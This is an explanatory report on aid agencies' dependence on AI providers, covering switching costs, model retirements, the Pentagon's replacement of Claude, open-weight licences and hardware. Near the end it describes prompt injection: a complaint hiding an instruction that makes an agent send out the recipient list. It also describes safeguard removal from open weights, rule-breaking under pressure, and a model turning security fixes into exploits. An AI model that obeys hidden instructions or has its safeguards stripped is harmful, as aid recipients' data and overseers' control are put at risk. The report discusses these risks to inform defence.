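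Lost skills reduce the time an agency can cope without a model, though they don't lengthen the move itself. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to highlight growths during colonoscopies. Doctors working without the AI found growths in 28.4% of examinations before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards, though the patients may have differed between the two periods. An aid worker who has not written a needs report without AI for two years could well have lost some skill too, and take longer to write one.

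### How well a prompt travels

A prompt tuned for one model is usually not the best prompt for another. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites several earlier findings of this, including one that the best prompt templates don't carry over even between models of the same family. Before switching providers, an agency needs to know how much worse its existing prompts might perform on the new model.

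Moving a tuned prompt to another model loses little accuracy on average. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested models on 400 language reasoning questions, using standing instructions tuned for other models. Compared with the models' ordinary instructions, these lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average, and about 90% of the answers stayed the same. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) found slightly better results. Prompts tuned for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 usually beat plain prompts on GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 too, though by less than on DeepSeek-V3, and in a few cases they did worse.

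The average hides big differences between models. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), a prompt tuned for one model improved all seven others at chess puzzles, while a prompt tuned for another made five of them worse. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) tested prompts that researchers had cut to the bare minimum. Those cut for Google's small Gemma 2 model scored 96.7% on average on five other models, but prompts cut for some other models transferred much less well. An agency can't tell in advance how well its own prompts will transfer, and results from chess puzzles are a poor guide to how they will perform on a task such as a needs report from Darfur.

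Changing the model can also make an agent less likely to follow its rules, such as never sending a list of names outside the agency. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) swapped the model beneath an agent and measured how often the agent still obeyed its rules after someone pressed it to break them. It complied 97.1% of the time with Google's Gemma, and 94.5% and 93.8% with the Chinese models DeepSeek and GLM. At those rates, an agency that moved from Gemma to GLM would see its agent break rules under pressure more than twice as often, in 6.2% of cases instead of 2.9%.

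Even an upgrade from the same provider can make some answers worse while the overall score improves. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 test questions to successive OpenAI models, 50 times each, to tell real changes from chance. In upgrades that raised the overall score by up to 7.3 percentage points, the new model did reliably worse on up to 8.3% of the questions. An agency that checked only the overall score could approve a translator that is better overall but worse at the dialect the agency most needs. It should therefore score each dialect and type of complaint separately, which takes more examples and more of a speaker's time.

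### Most developers move late

Providers often retire hosted models. OpenAI, for example, scheduled six older models, including GPT-4, to shut down on 23 October 2026. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that replaced retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and matched 5,139 of them to official announcements. Kim estimates that 82% of moves away from retired models happened after the shutdown date. The median change came 39 days after it.

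This doesn't mean that four in five services broke. Two researchers read a sample of the late changes and classed 40% as repairs to a live service and 45% as planned changes with no sign of a fault. Some of the software was probably idle, and Kim could find only changes that developers had described in public.

Even so, the finding weakens the leaving-time test's assumption that an organisation starts to move on the day it hears the news. An agency with 60 days' notice and a 14-day move has to start by day 46 to avoid a gap. The median change in Kim's data came 158 days after the announcement.

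Longer notice seems to help. Anthropic gave 60 to 76 days' notice for three older Claude models, and developers made at least 86% of those changes late. OpenAI gave a year's notice before closing its Assistants API, a service for building assistants, and developers made 13% of the changes late. Replacing that service took a bigger rewrite, which may itself have encouraged planning, but the other retirements show the same pattern less clearly. Experience made no visible difference. Among 85 projects that went through more than one retirement, developers were late 73% of the time at both the first and later ones.

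Some failures went unnoticed because the software hid them. One app for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Others showed users an apology or returned nothing, in one case for weeks. A refugee who gets a polite apology from an agency's chatbot is unlikely to report a fault.

Only 8% of the changes that named a destination went to another provider. Most developers moved to a newer model from the company that had just retired their old one, presumably because that was easiest. This is a mild form of lock-in, where switching suppliers is so difficult that dissatisfied customers stay. The study can't show how many of these developers were dissatisfied.

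### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

The best-documented case of a large institution changing provider is the Pentagon's move away from Anthropic. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered most federal agencies to stop using the company's models immediately. The Pentagon got six months because Claude was already part of military platforms, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*.

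Officials had expected replacing Claude to be difficult. One conceded that it would be hard to do quickly because rival companies were "just behind" on specialised government work (Axios, *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). A senior official predicted that it would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle" (Axios, *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*, 2026).

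Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters story from 19 March, describes several ways that leaving a provider takes time. Palantir's Maven Smart System, the targeting platform that grew out of Project Maven, used prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, so Palantir had to replace the model and rebuild parts of the software. Developers stood to lose agents they had built to sift large amounts of data, and some staff went back to searching datasets by hand in Excel. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, said certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

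Some people also resisted switching. Staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still building things with Claude, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, hoping for a settlement. An IT contractor said career technical staff hated the order because they had only just got users comfortable with AI.

In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved, that Maven had moved months earlier, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. By then the six months had already run out, counting from either Trump's order or Defense Secretary Hegseth's formal designation on 3 March.

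If the remainder went to plan, the whole move took about seven months, much faster than Saunders predicted. The department may have shortened its approval process, since Vincent calls the migration "fast-tracked", but officials didn't explain to her how they certified the new systems. The Pentagon could also overrun the deadline without losing its service, because its own side had set it. An agency that overran a deadline set by its provider would lose its service.

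### Did the replacement work?

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said on 11 October that Claude had "already been replaced" at the Pentagon with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Two weeks later, Toh and Mullins wrote that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate substitute. They cite the BBC as reporting that the military was using OpenAI's models more widely, and two other outlets as reporting that it was struggling to remove Claude from critical systems.

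The two reports of a struggle date from March, when the work had barely begun, so they don't show that Michael was wrong in September. But Michael and Sankar both have an interest in a success story. Michael was defending his department's decision, and Sankar said that customers' ability to switch models was driving Palantir's commercial growth. Neither offered a measurement of how well Maven worked before and after the switch.

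Users' opinions are mixed. According to Michael, people on Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found xAI's Grok "way faster" than both. In March, a contractor told Reuters that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Both accounts could be right, since the companies released new versions in between.

Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude account achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official was describing GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified work, where ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on 31 August (Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The comparison mainly reflects the portal's limited connections to other software, which a better model would not have fixed. The official could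 not build agents there, connect other software or use a model inside an email inbox.

Michael regretted relying on a single model because it might have fallen behind its rivals and left troops with a worse tool. The Pentagon now uses open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, as well as models from the three companies whose models it was testing in June.

The Pentagon changed the language model inside the Maven platform in months, but it still depends on Palantir for the platform itself. Toh and Mullins point out that taxpayers funded Maven, but Palantir owns it and licenses it back to the military. Maven holds data from military sensors, commercial data brokers and the open web, as well as the tools that turn the data into targeting recommendations. Changing the platform would mean moving the data and tools and changing the habits of everyone who uses it.

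### Aid agencies and their technology suppliers

In February 2019 the World Food Programme also announced a five-year, $45 million partnership with Palantir to combine its scattered supply data so that staff could buy and ship food more cheaply. The agency said an earlier tool built with Palantir had saved more than $30 million. Dozens of privacy and human rights groups objected in an open letter, partly because Palantir also worked for American intelligence and immigration agencies. The World Food Programme replied that Palantir would get no data that could identify the people the agency fed.

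That promise concerned privacy, and the agency could have kept it and still become locked in. Once one company's software combines purchasing, shipping and stock records, staff build their reports and routines around it. A replacement would have to reproduce all of them without interrupting food deliveries. Nobody outside the agency knows how long that would take, so outsiders can only guess how strong the lock-in is.

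The World Food Programme found that people were diverting food aid in Yemen's capital, Sana'a, and wanted to register recipients biometrically, for example by fingerprint. The Houthi authorities, who control the city, objected to the agency's control over the data. On 20 June 2019 the agency suspended part of its food aid there, which affected about 850,000 people. The two sides reached an agreement in August and distribution resumed.

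The dispute was about who would hold the data, and nothing public shows that the Palantir deal caused it. But it points to a delay in changing providers that software companies rarely face. An aid agency may need consent for its registration system from whoever controls the territory. If the agency later changes the AI company behind that system, it may have to obtain consent again, and commanders used to the existing arrangement may use the change to reopen the terms.

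Suppliers often charge very little at first. Until July 2025 Microsoft gave eligible charities up to ten free licences for Business Premium, one of its fuller office packages. It then withdrew the offer, and charities had to choose between a discount and a more basic free version. In December 2025 Anthropic offered non-profits discounts of up to 75%. If a 75% discount ended, a charity's bill would quadruple, and by then its prompts and files would be in the supplier's product and its staff would be trained to use it.

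Coppi calls free licensing of cloud and AI services "predatory gates" through which most aid organisations have to pass, while a few richer ones can plan for digital independence. That seems too harsh when a small organisation would otherwise have no decent software. His criticism of how aid agencies buy software is stronger. They mostly compare prices, and a free licence always comes out cheapest because the comparison leaves out the cost of leaving.

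Agencies also find it hard to fund a change of provider. Senior managers told Coppi that they struggled to justify large investments with unclear benefits, and internal discussions tended to stall when a proposal needed several years of planning. Teams that forecast weather and disasters were an exception. They joined the sector's digital services fairly recently, and experts told Coppi that this had left them freer to choose their own suppliers. Staying able to switch costs an organisation far less if it starts with an empty system than if it already has years of files in one supplier's product.

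An agency that builds its own tool can still lose it. Data Friendly Space and its partners started DEEP, a platform for sorting and analysing crisis reports, during the response to the 2015 Nepal earthquake. It closed in 2025 for lack of money.

### Forty tasks and four people

A hypothetical agency uses one provider's models for 40 tasks, and each task takes three person-days to move to a new provider and retest. Switching would take 120 person-days, so four staff would need 30 working days, or six weeks. This assumes that the agency has already approved the new provider.

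The June order covered only Anthropic's two newest models. The suspension lasted 19 days, from 12 June to the return of Fable 5 on 1 July, but only 12 of those were full working days. If the order had covered all of Anthropic's models for the same period, four people could have moved only 16 of the 40 tasks before the old model came back.

Doing the urgent tasks first would help only partly. If one person works on each task, nothing is ready before the end of the third day, so a translation service that can wait only a day would be down too long even if the team started with it. Suppose ten tasks can each wait at most five working days. The team finishes four on day three and the next four on day six, so six of the ten stop for too long.

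The three-day average also hides a lot of variation between applications. Kim's study sorted applications by how they used a model and measured how much code developers added when moving each kind. Applying those figures to the fictional agency gives a rough idea of which of its applications would take the most work to move.

| How the task uses the model | Share of applications in Kim's study | Tasks out of 40 | Median lines added per application | Lines for the agency |
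|---|---|---|---|---|
| prompt only | 78% | 31 | 6 | 186 |
| agents or tools | 13% | 5 | 63 | 315 |
| search of stored documents | 8% | 3 | 155 | 465 |
| fine-tuned model | 2% | 1 | 693 | 693 |

The one fine-tuned task accounts for about 42% of the new code, because the fine-tuning doesn't carry over to the new model and developers have to redo it. The 31 simple tasks together account for 11%. Lines of code are a crude measure of effort, since even a six-line change to a medical translator needs careful testing. But if each simple task took one day and the nine others took the remaining 89 days in total, the team would finish all the simple ones in eight working days. It would then have moved 31 tasks during the June suspension instead of 16, with the same total workload.

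Nobody knew on 12 June how long the suspension would last. An agency that moved 16 tasks would have spent 48 person-days and then had to decide whether to move them back. With hindsight, it would have done better to move only the tasks that could not wait.

The calculation also gives an estimate of what a free licence costs. At an invented rate of $300 a person-day, leaving would cost the agency $36,000. If the agency expects to leave once in four years, that averages $9,000 a year, so a paid product that is easier to leave may be cheaper.

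### Is the difficulty temporary?

Some companies have changed models fairly easily. Verint, which makes software for call centres, had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a service that handles 5.3 million chats a month. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts et al., 2026) describes how the team chose its successors. Eleven models passed the company's checks on criteria such as bias, privacy, licensing and cost. The team dropped two that could not reliably produce the output format its software needed, then others that were too slow or not clearly more accurate. It chose two models because the one available in every region could not process files. The team estimates that the new arrangement is faster, cheaper and at least as accurate.

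The old prompt needed hardly any work. Casey and colleagues concluded that it "generalizes surprisingly well", and neither their manual edits nor automatic tools clearly improved it. This supports the view that newer models follow instructions well enough to make careful rewriting unnecessary. But Verint was replacing an old, small model with newer ones, which makes improvement easier. It also changes models about once a year, had its own test questions, and had three people check 146 answers by hand to calibrate its automatic scoring. Few aid agencies have such regular practice, their own test questions or hand-checked answers.

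Practice with a good method seems to save time. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that Tursio, a software company, took a couple of months to change models the first time, and that a set of test cases and a fixed procedure cut this to a couple of weeks. The projects in Kim's study that went through several model retirements didn't become more punctual, perhaps because few had such tests. Only 4.5% of the changes Kim collected mentioned any such tests.

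AI agents can also do much of the migration work. In Kim's data, 43% of the changes credited an AI coding assistant as co-author. Other parts are being automated too. *Don't Start Over* (2026) moved personalised prompts through a chain of small open models without retraining on the original users' data, and performance dropped only slightly. If an assistant cut the fictional agency's three person-days per task to one, the whole move would take 40 person-days, or ten working days, which would fit inside the June suspension. However, the assistant would have to run on a model the agency could still use, and an agency that relies on one provider for everything may lose its translation system and its coding assistant at the same time.

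Falling token prices also help, because an agency can afford to run an old and a new model side by side on the same complaints for a month and compare them. But it still has to pay people, such as Tigrinya speakers, to read the comparisons, and cheaper tokens don't reduce that expense.

The evidence that changing provider need not be slow or costly comes mostly from software companies, and it is strongest for simple tasks in organisations that keep good tests. The Pentagon, which has far more money and staff than any aid agency, needed about seven months to switch. Models will probably get better at the writing and coding involved in a switch. But agencies would still have to complete data protection reviews and persuade the authorities in Sana'a to accept a new registration system, so tasks that depend on either may take almost as long to move as they do now.

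## Running open-weight models in-house

An organisation with its own copy of a model doesn't have to switch models when a provider retires one, raises its price or suspends an account. The organisation in Lebanon that keeps its model on an offline server already works this way. *The case for keeping your AI options open* (Dunham, 2026) reports that Michael Pelosi of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, told a conference that AI sovereignty means that you alone have access to "the off switch". Cohere gains customers when people worry about this, but Pelosi is right that the biggest change from downloading a model is who controls the off switch.

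### What a downloaded copy changes

Open weights are files that the agency stores on its own computer. A program called an inference engine uses them to produce answers without contacting the model's maker. The June order could take Fable 5 away from everyone because the weights were on servers that Anthropic controlled. If people had already downloaded the model, their copies would have kept running.

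The files also stay the same until the agency replaces them. Staff can confirm this by calculating a checksum, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, and comparing it with a new one a year later. The agency still needs to test its translator, but only when it changes something itself. Any slant the maker trained into the model stays too, but it can't get worse while the files stay the same, so staff who find it can warn their colleagues.

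Prompts and answers stay on the agency's machines, so no reviewer at an AI company can read the agency's notes about checkpoints, and no court can order the company to hand them over. A prosecutor can still serve a warrant on the agency, but the agency would know about it and could hire a lawyer. The agency also has to protect the logs itself, which is hard even for large organisations, as the 2022 cyberattack on the International Committee of the Red Cross showed.

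Providers' lists of supported countries also no longer apply. A colleague in Port Sudan who is barred from using Claude can use an open model on the agency's server in Nairobi, as long as the licence and sanctions law allow it.

### What the licence still controls

Anyone who downloads a model accepts its licence, and the word "open" covers very different ones.

| Model | Licence | Main conditions |
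|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss universities), gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence | keep the legal notices; each maker adds a short use policy |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | MIT, another standard open-source licence | keep the copyright notice |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | MIT with one addition | products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name |
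| Ergo (Amazon) | Amazon's own | a detailed use policy; larger hosting businesses need a separate contract |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | Meta's own | a use policy; companies based in the EU get no licence |
| NLLB-200 (Meta) | Creative Commons, non-commercial | no commercial use |

The Apache licence is the safest for an institution because the maker can't revoke it as long as the institution follows its terms. Meta's exclusion of European companies is the most worrying restriction because it depends on where the user is based, like a provider's list of supported countries.

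Ergo's terms are closer to a hosted provider's. According to *Amazon Ergo* (Cornelißen, 2026), the policy requires human oversight, testing and notices to users when the model helps with consequential decisions in medicine, law, credit or employment. Amazon doesn't intend the model for people under 18, which would be a problem for a charity that runs a homework chatbot for refugee children. It also hasn't designed or tested Ergo for uses that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as helping authorities examine asylum claims.

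The contract for hosting businesses could unintentionally affect charities. Amazon requires it for any company that offers Ergo to others over the internet if the total revenue of the company and its affiliates exceeds $20 million in twelve months. A large aid agency that ran Ergo for its local partners might exceed that limit if donations count as revenue.

Amazon would find such terms harder to enforce than a hosted provider would. It can't see what a downloaded copy does or suspend it, so it would have to learn of a breach and then take legal action. The agency could keep working during the dispute.

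### Chips, electricity and engineers

An institution that downloads a model still depends on its other suppliers. American rules introduced in 2023 require a licence to export advanced AI chips to a group of countries that includes Sudan, Somalia and Lebanon, though chips already installed there keep working. The agency can put its server in Nairobi or Geneva, but then its staff in Darfur need a working connection to it.

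Somebody also has to install, monitor and repair the model, which is awkward with Ergo. Cornelißen reports that vLLM, one of the most widely used inference engines, can so far run it only in a preview version, and that a popular program for smaller computers doesn't support it. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes TechCrunch as saying that Amazon optimised the model for its own chips and that it is unclear how easily others can run it. The fastest version, which produces 2,200 tokens a second instead of about 400, needs those chips (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*). Customers therefore have good reasons to use Amazon's cloud even though they can download the weights.

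The agency also becomes responsible for security patches. In 2025 researchers found a flaw with the highest possible severity score in an optional part of vLLM. AI is also shortening the time available for patching. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, used the Chinese open model GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*). Inference engines differ from browsers, but their developers also publish their fixes, so an agency that updates its server twice a year is taking a growing risk.

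Many agencies will therefore rent a server or pay a host to run the open model. The host can then suspend the account, obey an American court or go bankrupt, just as a model provider can. Choosing where the model is hosted may not help. Cornelißen found that Amazon's cloud offers Ergo in Frankfurt and Zurich only through global routing, which can send requests to data centres anywhere in the world.

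One advantage of hosted open models over Claude or ChatGPT is that a customer can switch hosts and keep the same model. The price comparison *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed nine companies offering Ergo two days after its release. The agency could keep its prompts, but it should repeat its tests, because hosts compress the weights to different degrees and set different limits on document length.

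### The models on offer in late 2026

The strongest open models come mostly from China. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Three days later, Alibaba previewed a model with 2.4 trillion (Tunguz (2026)). DeepSeek and Z.ai, which makes GLM, also release capable models. Amazon published Ergo on 1 December. Amazon executive Peter DeSantis conceded that it was "not quite as good" as the latest closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic (Gupta, *Amazon’s Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house*). Ergo scores 38 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 47 on an independent index by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models.

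Europe's largest open-weight model is Mistral Large 4. The French company Mistral trained it in about two months in its own European data centres, using 4,000 Nvidia chips and text in more than 160 languages (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). Mistral released the weights in late October under its own licence.

Model makers' comparisons need some care because their results can differ. Mistral called Mistral Large 4 the best open model for coding and reported a score of 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work done by typing commands. Five weeks later, Amazon (2026) reported that in its own runs of the test, Mistral Large 4 scored 30.1% and Ergo scored 46.2%. The two companies may have tested different settings or versions.

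Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open-weight model, in September 2025. It has versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The developers trained it on text in more than 1,000 languages and published the weights, the methods and the means to reconstruct the training data. Outsiders can therefore look for the source of a slant in Apertus, which they can't do with most commercial open models. Apertus remains far behind the leading models in general ability.

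### How far behind are open models?

Researchers usually express the gap between open and closed models in months. They take an open model's score on an index that combines many tests, find the first closed model to have reached that score, and count the time between the two releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June 2026, when the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, a level the closed GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model at the time, Fable 5, scored 60, so a user who chose GLM-5.2 gave up much more ability than a 3.4-month gap suggests.

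Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the frontier by four months on average since January. The gap on its own index was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch later found larger gaps in particular skills. In September it put open models about seven months behind on a test of reading furniture assembly photos, and in October six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated the cybersecurity gap at four to seven months (Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026)).

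Even these figures may overstate open models' capabilities. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models have qualities that benchmarks miss, which make them more robust and more generally useful than open models with similar scores. Office staff would notice this most because they keep giving the model new kinds of problems.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the type of work. In Amazon's comparison, Ergo scored 20.5 on a set of very long software tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 72.6. The comparison also includes GDPval-AA, a test of professional work such as writing reports and preparing spreadsheets. On that test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 89.0, between GPT-6 Astra (87.5) and Claude Opus 5.5 (90.8), and Ergo scored 86.2.

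GDPval-AA is much closer to what an aid agency does, but it may be too easy to separate good models from mediocre ones. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 78.7 on it, despite scoring below 5 on every coding test in the table. Fable 5.2 scored slightly lower than Ergo on GDPval-AA, though it beat Ergo by a wide margin on most of the coding tests. These results suggest that an agency would lose little by using an open model for ordinary office work, but a great deal by using one as an agent to rebuild its registration software.

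### What the hardware costs

To run quickly, a model has to fit in accelerator memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters needs about 1,000 GB, and one with 20 billion needs about 20 GB. Makers can save memory by rounding each parameter to half a byte, usually with a small loss of accuracy. The 1.1-trillion-parameter model Ergo comes in files of 2.22 TB at two bytes per parameter, 1.17 TB at one byte and 626 GB at about half a byte (TrustList's *Ergo launch*).

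The large open models use a design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the model for each token. Ergo uses 55 billion of its parameters at a time. This saves a lot of computing but no memory, because any part may be needed for the next token.

A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1,130 GB of accelerator memory. That is enough for Ergo's smallest version and the documents it is reading, but not for the one-byte version. Such a server costs $400,000 to $500,000, according to pricing guides Gupta cites. Kimi K3 would need about 1,400 GB even at half a byte per parameter, so the agency would have to buy two servers.

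Enthusiasts have found a cheaper way to run large models, by linking small desktop machines. Nvidia's GB10 has 128 GB of memory, and Kampman (2026), in *Local AI clustering with Dell's Pro Max GB10*, linked two of Dell's versions to run larger models at home. Eight GB10s have about 1,000 GB in total, and The Homelab Bench's *Amazon's 1.1T AI Model Runs on 8x NVIDIA GB10 Cluster (2025)* (2026) reports that a cluster of eight has run Ergo. The site prices the eight at $24,000, based on an early estimate, but at Nvidia's launch price of $3,999 each they would cost about $32,000 before networking.

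The cluster is slow, however. For each token, Ergo must read about 31 GB of weights (55 billion parameters at just over half a byte each). A GB10 reads about 273 GB a second, so if the machines work one after another, a single user gets at most nine tokens a second. A two-page report would take a couple of minutes, and longer if the model reasoned first. One team could tolerate that speed, but it is too slow for a public chatbot.

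Suppose an agency that translates complaints is choosing between buying and renting, and each request involves 1,000 tokens of instructions and text and a 500-token answer. Amazon charges $1 per million tokens sent to Ergo and $3 per million tokens of answers, so a request costs a quarter of a cent. Assume that the agency's own server costs $450,000 spread over four years, plus $25,000 a year for electricity and cooling, and 150 days of an engineer's time at the earlier rate of $300 a day. For a 20-billion-parameter model, assume a $4,000 workstation, $300 of electricity and 24 days of work a year, compared with hosts that charge $0.10 per million tokens sent and $0.40 per million tokens of answers.

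| Requests a day | Ergo, hosted | Ergo, own server | 20-billion model, hosted | 20-billion model, own workstation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $913 | $182,500 | $110 | $8,500 |
| 20,000 | $18,250 | $182,500 | $2,190 | $8,500 |
| 200,000 | $182,500 | $182,500 | $21,900 | $12,400 (four workstations) |

These are yearly costs. The server breaks even with Amazon's price at 200,000 requests a day, more than almost any aid agency has. The real break-even point is probably higher. Gupta reports that a technical site rented an eight-chip server to run Ergo and found it cost about twice what Amazon charges. Hosts keep their chips busy day and night with work from many customers, while an agency's server sits idle when the office closes.

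The workstation is a more realistic purchase. Handling a thousand complaints a day on it costs about $8,400 a year more than using a hosted small model, and 85% of the workstation's cost is staff time. The extra cost is slightly less than the $9,000 a year that the fictional agency with 40 tasks should set aside for changing provider. If one workstation could handle most of the agency's simple tasks, it would be reasonable to pay that much to avoid having to move them.

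Companies seem to be making similar calculations. Gupta cites a survey by the research firm Futurum in which 42% of businesses ran open-weight models in production, mostly for routine or sensitive work. Amazon's technology chief, Werner Vogels, told Fortune (2026) that firms worried about their AI bills were moving to cheaper open models. The savings come mostly from renting open models, because running them in-house usually costs more.

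### Which aid tasks can a small model do?

Public tests of small open models on real aid work are scarce, so an agency has to reason from related evidence, such as how these models compare with the tools aid workers already liked. When the Humanitarian Leadership Academy ran its first survey in 2025, most respondents already used AI every week, and ChatGPT's standard model was GPT-4o. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 129 on Epoch AI's index, while OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which fits on a single data-centre chip, scores 141. The index is weak evidence of translation ability, but if GPT-4o was good enough to draft a donor report, a much smaller open model probably is too.

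Languages with little written text online are the main exception. *IrokoBench*, which David Adelani and colleagues published in 2024, tested models on reasoning, mathematics and knowledge in 17 African languages. The best open model, the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, achieved only 63% of GPT-4o's performance. Both models are now old, and newer open models have been trained on more languages. But an agency that works in Oromo or Lingala should assume that the gap remains until its own tests show otherwise.

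For translation alone, a specialised model may do better than a general one. Meta's NLLB-200 translates between 200 languages, including Tigrinya and Somali, and its smallest version has 600 million parameters and runs on a laptop. In 2023 Nathaniel Robinson and colleagues tested ChatGPT on about 200 languages and found that it did worse than dedicated translation systems in 84% of them. ChatGPT has improved greatly since then, so the result doesn't show how today's systems compare, but it does show that a larger model isn't always better for languages with little text.

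NLLB's licence forbids commercial use. A charity should be able to use the model for its complaint line, but a translation firm working for the charity might not.

Vinck and Pham argue that the sector needs models that are "sufficiently useful, lean, multilingual" and open to inspection, not the most powerful ones. Digital Watch's *Building trustworthy AI for humanitarian response* summarises a similar argument by Jovan Kurbalija, who thinks that translation, guidance for volunteers and decision support depend more on well-organised local knowledge than on massive infrastructure. Neither argument comes with test results. Both are most convincing for sorting complaints by subject, searching an agency's own documents and drafting in widely used languages, and least convincing for noticing that a frightened person is hinting at abuse, which even large models do less well.

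Agencies could use HumSet, a shared collection of humanitarian documents from 2018 to 2021 that experts labelled by hand, to measure for themselves how well a small model sorts crisis reports, at least in the languages HumSet covers.

### Oxfam's model and KoboToolbox's example

Few charities can afford an engineer for 150 days a year, but several could share one. Oxfam International planned to develop a language model in 2026 and 2027 for international aid organisations, and hoped to host it in Kenya. Its chief information officer, Kenny Kamal, said people in the Global South would develop and run it (Future of Good's *Custom LLMs and collaborative datasets*).

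Kamal expected problems with infrastructure, and Oxfam had found that its own data was too disconnected to train AI easily. He did not say whether Oxfam would train a model from scratch or adapt an open one, but it will almost certainly have to adapt one. Mistral trained its model on 4,000 chips for about two months, which would cost around $17 million in computing alone at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. A model built on Mistral's or Moonshot's weights would still be subject to that company's licence and keep whatever slant the company had trained into it.

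Even so, the plan would give aid agencies a host that shares their aims and is outside the United States. It might also keep expertise inside the sector. Kamal warned that an organisation that outsources everything to a vendor pays more and has to rely on the vendor even to change platforms. But smaller charities would then depend on Oxfam, which could set conditions or close the service.

KoboToolbox, a data collection tool, has dealt with the same problem. A non-profit owns and maintains the software, which works offline, and anyone can inspect and run its code. Vinck and Pham say that to be trustworthy, the tool had to work in difficult conditions as well as being free and open, and someone had to maintain it, document it, train users and answer their questions. For an AI model, they would add rules on who decides about changes, who pays for maintenance and who can object.

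Those rules matter most when money runs out. DEEP, the platform for crisis reports, closed even though several organisations shared it. A shared model would need income that doesn't depend on one donor's grant, and users would need the right to keep the adapted weights if it closed. KoboToolbox's owner is also based in the United States, so an American order could reach its hosted service. Organisations that run the software on their own servers could still use it.

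### Misuse and missing safeguards

Anyone can remove the safeguards from an open model, and nobody can recall the weights once they are released. Cornelißen found copies of Ergo with its safeguards removed circulating online a day after its release. Using one breaks Amazon's licence, but that is unlikely to deter a criminal. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox are a sign of what such models can do.

This is a serious argument against releasing the most capable models, but it is weak when applied to an aid agency using a model that is already public, because a hacker gains nothing from the agency's copy. Still, if governments decided that such releases were too dangerous, agencies that had counted on new open models would suffer.

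A more practical problem for agencies running open models is that the models' safeguards vary greatly. In Mistral's tests, Mistral Large 4 refused 97% of harmful requests about hacking, Kimi K3 94% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only 51%. Mistral chose the tests, but the American government's AI testing centre, CAISI, also found weak safeguards in DeepSeek's models in 2025. In its tests, agents built on one of those models were on average twelve times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in text they were reading. If an agency used such an agent to read complaints, someone could hide an instruction in a complaint telling the agent to send out the list of recipients.

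Hosted providers add filters that catch some of these attacks. An agency that runs its own model has to add its own filters or give the model no access to anything sensitive. In return, no outside filter will block the model's answer when a nurse asks about blast injuries.

### Censorship in Chinese models

DeepSeek's app censors answers in two ways. A filter on the company's servers can delete an answer while the user is reading it, and the model learned in training to avoid certain subjects or slant its answers about them. An institution that downloads the weights and runs the model on its own machines avoids the filter, but the effects of the training remain.

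In 2025, CAISI ran DeepSeek's models on its own servers and found that they still repeated inaccurate claims favoured by the Chinese government, four times as often as American models did. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious security flaws 19% of the time, and up to about one and a half times as often when the request mentioned a politically sensitive subject such as Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the increase was probably a side effect of training rather than sabotage.

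Institutions that have their own copy of a model can try to retrain it. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had trained on 40,000 prompts about censored topics. It reported that the model answered questions on those topics fully without losing reasoning ability. Customers could not do this to a hosted model. But retraining works best on subjects that the people doing it thought of, and Perplexity had its own view of the right answers.

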